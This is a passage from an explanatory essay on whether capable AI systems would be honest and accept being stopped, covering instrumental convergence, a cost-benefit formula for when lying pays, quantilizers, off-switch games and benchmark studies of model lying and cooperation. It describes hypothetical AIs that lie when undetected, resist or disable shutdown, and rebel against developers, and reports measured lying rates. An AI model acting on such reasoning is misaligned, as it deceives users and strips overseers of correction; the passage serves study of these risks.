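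A machine that accepted the conclusion of every sound moral argument might reach conclusions we wouldn't like. Kornai can imagine one deciding to kill everyone except a single "Noah" family and start again. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine gets almost everything else. People could insist on this only if they still controlled the machine's values, because a machine that cared solely about total pleasure would regard a galaxy set aside for us as a terrible waste.

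## When would an optimiser tell the truth, and when would it stop?

An optimiser with no moral concern might still tell the truth and leave people alone if that were the best way to achieve its goal. We can partly predict when this would happen without knowing the goal, because some things are useful for almost any goal.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to stop people from turning it off. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources. Nobody gave it a goal of surviving or stealing, but both help it play more chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, although some adults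 in his audiences have angrily disputed it.

Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

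An agent has these reasons only if its goal concerns the future. A program whose only goal is to answer the current question gains nothing by surviving until tomorrow. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Eric Drexler's view that a collection of AI tools could do superhuman research without containing any agent that makes long-term plans. It also reports Bostrom's worry that agents would be so useful that people would build them anyway.

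Bostrom's list does not include telling the truth or knowing when to stop. Whether an optimiser would do either depends on what it would gain.

### When does a lie pay?

Suppose an agent values the truth only as a means. Other people's trust is worth *V* to it, and a particular lie would gain it *g*. There is a chance *p* that somebody will discover the lie, in which case the agent loses their trust. On average, then, the lie costs it *p* × *V*, and it will lie when

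*g* > *p* × *V*.

Say a lie to a steel supplier would gain the paperclip maximiser 10 tonnes of paperclips, but being found out would lose it the supplier's trust, which is worth 100 tonnes. If the supplier has a 20% chance of finding out, the expected loss is 20 tonnes, so the machine tells the truth. It lies if the chance is below 10%, because the expected loss is then smaller than the gain.

Such an agent would tell the truth most of the time, because it has nothing to gain by lying about most subjects and would have to keep its lies consistent. Its record of true statements would also make its occasional lies more believable.

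Greater intelligence could make the agent either more or less honest. It helps the agent see how much it would lose if people stopped trusting it, which is a reason to tell the truth. It also helps the agent invent a lie that nobody will detect. The table shows three agents that could each gain 10 by lying.

| Agent | Value it puts on trust | Chance that someone finds out | Expected loss | What it does |
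|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, clumsy liar | 30 | 20% | 6 | Lies |
| Far-sighted, clumsy liar | 100 | 20% | 20 | Tells the truth |
| Far-sighted, skilful liar | 100 | 5% | 5 | Lies |

The least able and the most able agents both lie. Ruffle and Tobol thought their more intelligent participants were honest because they were better at thinking through the consequences of a lie. If so, those participants belong in the middle row, and we can't assume that someone far more intelligent would be more honest still.

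Some features of AI might keep it in the middle row. A company may sell the same system to millions of customers, so one exposed lie could lose the company the trust of all of them. People can also test a machine repeatedly on questions whose answers they know. They can have other machines check what it tells them too, and a skilful liar has no great advantage over an equally skilful investigator.

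But trust becomes less valuable to an agent as it needs people less, for the same reason that a much stronger player had little to fear from the end of cooperation. The possible gain from a lie may also grow. If one lie could put the agent permanently beyond anyone's control, it would hardly matter if everyone found out the next day.

A long record of honesty is therefore weak evidence about what such an agent will do in a new situation. The paperclip maximiser might deal honestly with its supplier for ten years because the supplier audits every delivery, then start cheating when the audits stop. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. It might promote human welfare while this led to more decimals, but if it came to expect more decimals from destroying us, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

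### Being right and saying so

An optimiser should have calibrated confidence, since accurate beliefs help with nearly any goal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can use its old press, which will make 60 paperclips, or a new one, which has an even chance of making 100 or none. If it has to choose now, it should use the old press, since the new one makes only 50 on average. If it can test the new press first without losing any production, it will use whichever is better, and can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 paperclips. The test is therefore worth 20 paperclips on average, even though half the time it won't change which press the maximiser uses.

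The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general, as Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. If information is free, an agent that maximises its expected results and is certain to update its beliefs correctly never expects to do worse by getting the information before it chooses. The theorem holds whatever the agent's goal, whether it wants to cure malaria or spread it.

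The theorem does not imply that an optimiser will want to know everything. Bostrom points out that information which could never change an agent's decisions is worth nothing to the agent, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. Learning also takes time and effort. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. We should expect an optimiser to be well calibrated about whatever affects its plans, and perhaps badly informed about the rest.

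However, a machine may tell other people that it is more confident than it really is. If it is 75% sure that a bridge design is safe, it will make better plans by believing 75%, but it may get more contracts by saying 90%. This kind of lie is unusually hard to detect. Suppose the machine says "90%" about twenty designs and fifteen turn out to be safe, which matches its private estimate of 75%. An honest forecaster whose 90% estimates were accurate would still do that badly about one time in 23, so a customer couldn't be sure that the machine had lied.

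Whether an optimiser presented itself modestly would also depend on what served its goal. It would boast if boasting brought in customers, and play down its abilities if it expected people to restrict a machine they thought too capable. We couldn't infer from either behaviour how highly it really rated itself.

### A million paperclips

A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible never has enough, because one more is always better. Even a goal limited to one place can require a lot of material. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goals concern only its home planet. It could still use material from other star systems to build defences around that planet, or to build computers that work out how to run the planet better. If self-copying spacecraft could gather this material with very little effort, even a slight benefit would justify collecting it. He adds that the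 argument is weaker for an agent without such technology, or one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

Giving the machine a fixed target, such as exactly one million paperclips, would not necessarily make it stop. Suppose it has made them and is 99% sure that it counted correctly and that every one meets the specification. If a recount would find and correct nine out of ten mistakes, it would raise the machine's chance of success to 99.9%, and another of the same quality would raise it to 99.99%. The gains shrink each time but never reach zero. Bostrom, whose own example is a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips, says it would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources to run the tests, so long as no other action would serve its goal better.

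The machine might also see a reason to guard its paperclips, and perhaps to disarm anyone who might come near, because somebody could melt them down. Even if its goal is a fixed number of paperclips, there is no limit to how sure it wants to be of having them.

We could penalise the machine for its efforts. If each recount carried a penalty equal to a 0.1-point fall in its chance of success, the machine would recount once, gaining 0.9 points, and then stop, because a second recount would gain only 0.09. This works if the penalties cover everything the machine might use or damage. If its designers penalise electricity use but forget about forests, it could destroy forests without penalty.

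### Settling for less than the best

Another remedy is to stop the machine from maximising. A "satisficer" accepts any action that meets a fixed standard. If the standard is a 95% chance of having made a million paperclips, the machine can stop once it is 99% sure it has made them.

Nothing in this rule requires a satisficer to stop. Another recount would also meet its standard, and so would covering the planet with machines for counting paperclips. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions the objection that a satisficer might even build a maximiser, since that would be a very effective way to meet its standard. A satisficer may well be less dangerous than a maximiser, but it would be safe only if something else made it choose a harmless action from the acceptable ones.

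The announcement describes a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, that is meant to supply this missing part. The design, called a "quantilizer", starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in its position, and weights each by how likely the person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by how well they would serve its goal and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

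Suppose a stockbroker is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 trading plans and doesn't realise that the most profitable one would crash the market. A machine told only to make money, and able to foresee each plan's profits, would choose that plan every time. A quantilizer set to the top 10% would choose at random among the 100 most profitable plans, so it would have a 1% chance of crashing the market, compared with the broker's 0.1%.

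The ratio is ten because the quantilizer discards nine-tenths of the possibilities, which makes each of the others ten times as likely. Taylor showed that its expected harm is therefore at most ten times the human's, whatever form the harm takes. For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. The method's main attraction is that designers don't need to list what could go wrong. They still have to choose between safety and usefulness, since a machine limited to the better half of what people already do is very safe but not much better than people.

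The guarantee weakens when the machine acts repeatedly. Suppose crashing the market takes two reckless trades in a row, and a human has a 1 in 100 chance of making each. The human will make both once in 10,000 times. A 10% quantilizer might have a 1 in 10 chance of making each, so it would make both once in 100 times, a hundred times as often as the human. If a disaster takes six such steps, the quantilizer could be up to a million times as likely to cause it.

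MIRI acknowledges this problem and two others. The method depends on how designers specify the ordinary actions, and it does badly if those actions often have extremely good or bad results. Ten times an average gardener's harm is tolerable, but ten times an average general's might not be. *Quantilization*, an online reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

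The research group Forethought proposes making AI systems averse to risk instead. Such a system would still maximise, but each extra paperclip would matter less to it than the one before. Suppose it can either accept 300,000 paperclips from its developers or rebel, with an even chance of getting a million or nothing. An ordinary maximiser would rebel, because rebelling yields 500,000 paperclips on average. But if the system values paperclips at the square root of their number, the developers' offer is worth about 548 to it and rebelling only 500, so it accepts the offer.

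One reader objected that a machine like this would rebel only when it was certain to win, so people would get no warning from earlier, failed attempts. The reply was that developers could reward the machine for revealing that it or other machines had the wrong goals, and that this evidence would serve as a warning. That seems a fair answer as long as the developers have something to offer, but it doesn't address a machine that can take what it wants without risk.

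### Letting people switch it off

If we can't specify when a machine should stop, we might keep the power to stop it ourselves. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested on the radio that people might control intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

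Russell and three colleagues looked for a machine that would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), their paper, describes a robot whose goal is to give a person what she wants, although it isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

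Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits for her decision, and she knows what she wants, she will approve the plan if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. The robot can then expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it does best by waiting.

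The robot leaves the switch alone because her decision gives it information, as the free test of the new press did. It doesn't need to value obedience. If lightning were equally likely to trigger the switch whether the plan was good or bad, the robot would be right to protect itself, since it would learn nothing from the lightning about what she wanted.

The argument works only if the robot is unsure and the person is a good judge of what she wants. Here is how the robot's best choice changes with its confidence in the plan, both when she never makes a mistake and when she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

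| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she is never wrong | Waiting, if she is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the last row, a small chance of human error is enough to make the robot act without asking. With these payoffs, it waits only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

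#### When people make mistakes

Sometimes a robot ought to ignore us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But a robot with mistaken confidence in itself would also keep the switch from an adult.

Neth adapts Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The advantage is so small that Rob will stop asking if it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will be misleading. This limit is much lower than the 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, because Rob thinks Alice would lose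 little from a bad booking but might miss a lot if she wrongly refused a good one.

People often give misleading answers. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth doubts that designers could simply teach a machine to ignore these possibilities, because the machine needs to understand human psychology accurately for much of its work. A hotel booking is easy to cancel, but Rob might be just as confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

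Alice could insist that Rob listen before acting. By Good's theorem, Rob would never expect to lose by listening, as long as it could still ignore her. If it thought 2% of answers were misleading, it would hear her refuse and book the hotel anyway.

Neth also argues that the off-switch game fails at its purpose, because whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and those may be as hard to get right as an exact description of human wishes. Designers had hoped to avoid needing that description by making the robot unsure what people want, so that it would let them correct it.

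People can also make mistakes because they know less than the machine does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the human each see only part of the situation. The robot shares the human's goals and the human reasons perfectly, but the best strategy for the pair sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown. More communication never makes them worse off on average, but a limited exchange of information can make the robot defer less often.

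#### When the robot is wrong about what it is unsure of

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is unsure what the human wants, as the theory recommends, but it believes the risky option is better either way. It therefore ignores the human's advice and then the human's instruction to shut down.

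Carey tries several repairs:

- Programmers can force the robot to obey a shutdown order. This works until it finds a way to avoid the situations in which people can give one.
- They can reward it generously for shutting down. Then a robot without the error will also want to shut down, and nobody gets any work out of it.
- They can compensate it for whatever it would lose by shutting down. It then has no reason to avoid the button, unless avoiding it brings some trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the button itself.

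The first repair still helps, because it makes a faulty robot harmless as long as the robot can't get around the button. Carey thinks people need an off switch mainly for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on one small part that engineers can check thoroughly. In the off-switch game, the switch instead depends on the robot's entire model of human values.

#### When the uncertainty runs out

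Even a robot with no programming errors may not stay uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their game the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. A real machine could also read her letters or watch what she buys. It might disable the switch, find out what she wants in some other way, and then decide for itself. If its confidence rose from 60% to 99% in the table, the benefit of waiting for a perfect judge would fall from 4 to 0.1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fallible, a robot that isn't uncertain will disable its off switch.

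This would be harmless if the robot had learned what people really want, since there would be little need to switch it off, but it is dangerous if the robot becomes certain of something false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in our favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would use our advice to learn the colour, and after that it would have no reason to listen to us.

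Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. A robot that can't tell good plans from bad ones has nothing worthwhile to propose. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more plans to choose from, so it may be greatest for the most capable machines.

### Wanting to be honest

All these difficulties arise when an agent tells the truth or stops only because doing so serves another goal. An agent could also have honesty or restraint as a final goal, like the shopkeeper who gives correct change even to customers who could never find out. The orthogonality thesis allows such goals just as it allows the goal of making paperclips. Bostrom says that people might be able to build a superintelligence that values humility and selflessness, with deliberate effort, but that it is probably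 easier to build one that only wants to calculate pi.

Instrumental convergence would then work in our favour. An agent has reason to preserve its final goals, so an honest one would resist becoming dishonest, just as the paperclip maximiser resists giving up its goal of making paperclips. Some agents might choose to become trustworthy, like the machine that rewrote its goal to win over its programmers. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal for the same reason. It would then keep them even after it had nothing left to gain from doing so, as long as it could no longer reverse the change.

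In the lying calculation, caring about honesty for its own sake adds a further penalty, *h*, to every lie. The agent now lies only when *g* > *p* × *V* + *h*. If *h* is 50, it won't lie for a gain of 10 even if nobody could find out. But it will lie for a gain of 200 when detection is unlikely, so caring about honesty this much prevents only the lies that would gain it little.

We could make *h* so large that no number of paperclips could outweigh it, but then the recounting problem returns. Anything the agent says might turn out to be a lie by some standard, so if avoiding lies matters more than all its other goals combined, its safest policy is never to speak.

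It is also hard to specify what the agent should avoid. If the rule forbids false statements, the agent can still mislead people with true ones, just as a seller can say that a car has had only one owner without mentioning that it was damaged in a flood. If the rule forbids saying what the agent believes to be false, the agent has a reason not to investigate claims it would like to make. If its goal is to minimise the number of lies, it might tell one lie to prevent two, or stop other people from talking. If its goal is for people to have true beliefs, it might implant those beliefs by force.

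Omohundro warns that a machine will treat a barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own program, he says, it might build other machines to run the changed program for it. Similarly, a machine with a revulsion against lying might get someone else to lie for it. A machine that cared about honesty wouldn't want to do this, but its designers would have to make it care about deception in general rather than just about its own words.

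Honesty also depends on the agent's beliefs and intentions, but the people training it mostly see only what it says. If they reward it for statements that seem true to them, it may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn to say whatever they will believe. These policies differ only where the trainers are mistaken, and in those cases the trainers will reward the false statement.

Restraint is no easier to define. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out what people want from a machine with an off switch. It should let them turn it off without trying to get them to do so, and work effectively the rest of the time. An agent that puts a single value on every outcome has trouble meeting all these demands at once. If it values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to protect itself from the switch, and if it values shutdown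 more, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it values the two exactly equally, a benefit as small as the spare parts from Carey's button is enough to decide what it does.

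## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

The paperclip maximiser is hypothetical, but researchers can run experiments on language models. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that developers set by training it on text. Larger models are usually more capable. Many recent models are "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. After the first round of training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and behave well, for instance by rewarding answers that people approve of.

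It is hard to tell from comparing models whether capability improves behaviour, because newer models are usually both more capable and more heavily trained to behave well. Either change could explain why a newer model behaves better, and if it behaves worse, its developers may have rewarded something other than good behaviour.

### Moral judgement

The clearest improvement is in moral judgement. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million human decisions about driverless cars that can't avoid killing someone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models, with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, on thousands of similar dilemmas. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the number and ages of the people at risk. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor affected a model's choices,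 then measured how far the model's nine figures were from the human participants' figures.

Larger models were closer to people. Each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase. Reasoning models were also closer, especially among smaller models.

An earlier comparison of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), also found that larger open-source models were closer to human judgements, with a correlation of −.54 between size and distance. But newer versions weren't reliably closer than older ones. When Meta updated its 8-billion-parameter Llama model from version 3 to 3.1, the distance doubled from 0.8 to 1.6.

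A model whose judgements are closer to people's isn't necessarily more moral. The human participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to save people of high social status than people of low status, and they preferred saving fit people to saving overweight ones. A model that ignored status and weight would score as further from human judgement, though many people would consider it more moral.

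Myers and Everett attribute the match with human judgements mainly to safety training, but Takemoto found some evidence against this. After accounting for size, a model's release date didn't help predict how closely its judgements matched people's. If better training were responsible, later models should have matched more closely than earlier ones of the same size. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so such a difference had little time to appear. Takemoto also preferred models already trained to follow instructions, because those without this training often give unusable answers. So size seems to improve moral judgement among trained models, but we can't tell whether it would do so without the training.

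These dilemmas also test only moral competence. A model can learn from its training text whom people would save, but that does not mean it shares their values.

### Honesty under pressure

Many tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are true, so models that know more do better on them. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoided this problem by also finding out what each model believed. They asked a factual question three times in a neutral way, and treated the answer as the model's belief only if it was consistent. They also put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, even if that belief was mistaken, but didn't count dodging the question as lying.

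Lying was common, with rates among ten leading models of the time ranging from 27% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. To check their verdicts, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had just lied. Its answers agreed with theirs 84% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of .87) but less honest (−.60). The second figure probably overstates the decline in honesty, because the test counts a lie only when a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently, and larger models hold consistent beliefs on more of the questions. For example, if two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs, but one has such beliefs on 60% of the questions and the other on 90%, their lying rates will be 30% and 45%, though neither is more inclined to lie. Even so, the results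 don't support the hope that honesty improves with scale.

The test may also partly measure obedience. A model that writes a misleading press statement because a user wants one is helping the user deceive others, and larger models may be better at working out what the user wants. This would still be a failure of honesty, but it differs from lying to achieve the model's own goal.

Ren and colleagues found some evidence that models' priorities affect how often they lie. They asked models to compare outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that gave honest outcomes more weight tended to lie less.

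The models in that study are now old, but newer measurements are no more encouraging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later, similar experiment in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. Neither greater scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty, and models of similar size and accuracy differed widely between model families.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared how accurately models estimated facts about hospital departments with how much their estimates shifted when a prompt pushed them towards a negative answer. Newer models were more accurate when asked neutrally, but their estimates shifted more when the prompt was slanted. This result comes from a single dataset. A model that changes its estimate isn't necessarily lying, because it may have taken the prompt as evidence, but its answer is still less useful to someone who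 wants an independent opinion.

#### Thinking before answering

Reasoning can make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. In studies of people that the researchers cite, participants became less honest when they had time to deliberate.

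Better arguments don't seem to be the whole explanation. The researchers gave another model the reasoning without its conclusion and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only 53% when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. Much of the reasoning just listed the pros and cons of both options.

Yuan and colleagues think honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. When they reworded a dilemma, asked for a new answer or added random noise to the model's internal activity, deceptive recommendations often became honest, but the reverse was rare. Reasoning may have a similar effect because it gives the model more chances to move away from a deceptive answer. If so, reasoning makes a model more honest only when its honest answers are already the more stable ones, and a model trained differently might drift towards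 deception instead.

The models in this study were also advising someone else and had no raise of their own to lose. The results show that reasoning improves moral advice, but reasoning might not make a model more honest when a lie would help it complete its own task.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a test in which the adviser does have something to gain. It uses a standard economic model of advice, in which an adviser knows a number and a listener has to act on what the adviser says. The adviser wants the listener to act as if the number were somewhat different, as a broker might want a client to invest a little more than is good for him. A listener who knows this won't trust precise claims, so in theory the adviser does best to say only which range the number falls in.

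When told how many ranges there should be, the reasoning models could work out where the boundaries lay. The strongest did so in 84 to 99% of its messages, while the models without reasoning never did. The reasoning models showed no tendency to use the strategy to mislead. But vagueness left the adviser worse off than telling the truth in 29 of 32 cases, because the listener had already learned to adjust for the adviser's habits. The models' behaviour therefore fits an honest adviser, but also a selfish one that saw it would do better by telling the truth. The paper proposes testing them next in cases where vagueness benefits the adviser.

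### Admitting ignorance

Language models often invent an answer when they don't know one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models can decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of these it answered wrongly instead of declining. If a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

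On this measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%. Both were highly capable for late 2025, but Gemini guessed far more readily.

Very weak models can do well on this test. In one of Artificial Analysis's later rankings, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that ranked far from the top for accuracy. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate is therefore a better measure of how readily a model guesses than of how reliable its answers are, as these two imaginary models show.

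| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses often | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 18% |
| Knows little, guesses seldom | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 47% |

The second model has a much better hallucination rate, but nearly half of what it tells people is false.

A well-calibrated model can still have a high hallucination rate. It might reasonably give an answer it is 60% sure of, especially if it states its confidence. Still, users who get wrong answers without warning have good reason to care about the hallucination rate, and a model that guesses on most of the questions it can't answer is not being modest about what it knows.

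Developers can change the rate quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the newer model took first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of intelligence. Google therefore got a model that guesses less without giving up capability. But capability alone doesn't lower the rate, since Gemini 3 Pro was already highly capable when its rate was 88%.

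### Cooperation

Two 2025 studies of economic games suggested that reasoning makes models selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players choose whether to put their points into a shared pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them. Each point contributed becomes two points for the group, but the contributor gets only half a point back, so contributing helps the group at the player's own expense.

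The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developer, playing each game 100 times.

| Ordinary model / reasoning version | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

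In every row, the reasoning version cooperated less than the ordinary one, but the size of the gap varied greatly. The gap was very small for Claude, and DeepSeek's ordinary model rarely cooperated to begin with.

These games lasted only one round, so a selfish player should defect. The models may have treated the game as an exam question with a correct answer, since economics textbooks present it that way. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the decision into steps, and the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to act in its own interest. This may reflect a misunderstanding of what the researchers wanted more than greed.

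That explanation is less convincing for the repeated version. Groups of four played ten rounds, knowing only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by benefiting from their contributions while contributing less itself, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Proto and colleagues had found that abler students cooperated more in a repeated game because they stuck to what earned them more in the long run, but o1's reasoning led to a poor result even for o1.

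*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI players over 15 rounds of a similar game in which they could pay to reward or punish one another. Meta's Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, contributed at least three-quarters of its tokens 92% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed a quarter or less 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time.

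But one reasoning model in that study, o3-mini, doesn't fit the title, because it became more generous on average when it reasoned more. Users can choose how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens out of 20 at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. That was still less than the ordinary models contributed. At the highest setting, it was also more erratic and made very small contributions 30% of the time.

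#### Later models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about as good as each other at coordinating and competing, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's.

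So the 2025 finding doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. Some companies' more capable models cooperated more than their less capable ones. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its most capable ones about 70%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano.

However, the models in these comparisons did not all face the same opponents. The smaller models played against one another as well as against simple programs with fixed strategies, while most of the strongest models faced only the programs. This matters because many models copy their partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and under 5% after its partner had defected. Such a model will look kind or unkind depending on its partner, so different opponents may explain some of the difference between cheap and expensive models.

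The last round is more informative, because players can't be punished for defecting in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. It behaved like the shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheated customers don't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, well above the 10 to 20% typical of people.

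Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, and finds that Claude's written reasoning mentions fairness to the end of the game. But he accepts that Claude may just not be inclined to work out what the last round implies. Claude's habit of copying its partner would also produce much the same result if about six in ten of its partners had cooperated in the previous round. We could learn more by telling Claude plainly that it would gain by defecting and that nobody could respond.

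A newer experiment, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), tested reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The reasoning models gave more weight to their partner's strategy than ordinary models did, and their explanations often included accurate calculations. Unlike the ordinary models, they cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was best for everyone, including themselves. Reasoning seems to help models identify what a game rewards. How they use that knowledge when a game rewards selfishness varies by developer.

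### Changing conduct without changing ability

It is often easy to change a model's conduct without making it more or less intelligent, which should be hard if good conduct comes from intelligence. Ren and colleagues added a short instruction to be honest and truthful to a small Llama model's prompts, and its honesty score rose by 12%, though the instruction added nothing to the model's knowledge. They got similar gains by adjusting the model's internal activity, but neither method completely stopped it from lying.

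Training a model on one narrow task can also make it behave worse in unrelated ways, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in work that Affonso cites. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". In the best-known example, models trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

A little extra training on bad code changed how the models behaved across many subjects, though it can hardly have transformed their intelligence. This supports the orthogonality thesis in one respect, by showing that two models with similar abilities can behave very differently.

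But it also shows that a model's traits are connected, since training that changed how the models wrote code also changed other parts of their conduct. One possible reason is that models learn from human writing, in which people who sabotage their customers' software tend to be malicious in other ways. This gives some support to Heylighen's view that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. Developers who want an unusual combination of traits, such as a model that is ruthless in chess and gentle elsewhere, may therefore find that training for one affects the other.

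Such combinations are still possible. But if good traits tend to come together in language models, training a model to be honest might also make it kinder, and a small mistake in training could spoil many traits besides the ones the developers were working on.

### Wrong goals or no goals?

The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it pursues one goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail in this way or in ways that serve no goal.

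They divided a model's errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The two add up to the total error:

error = bias² + variance.

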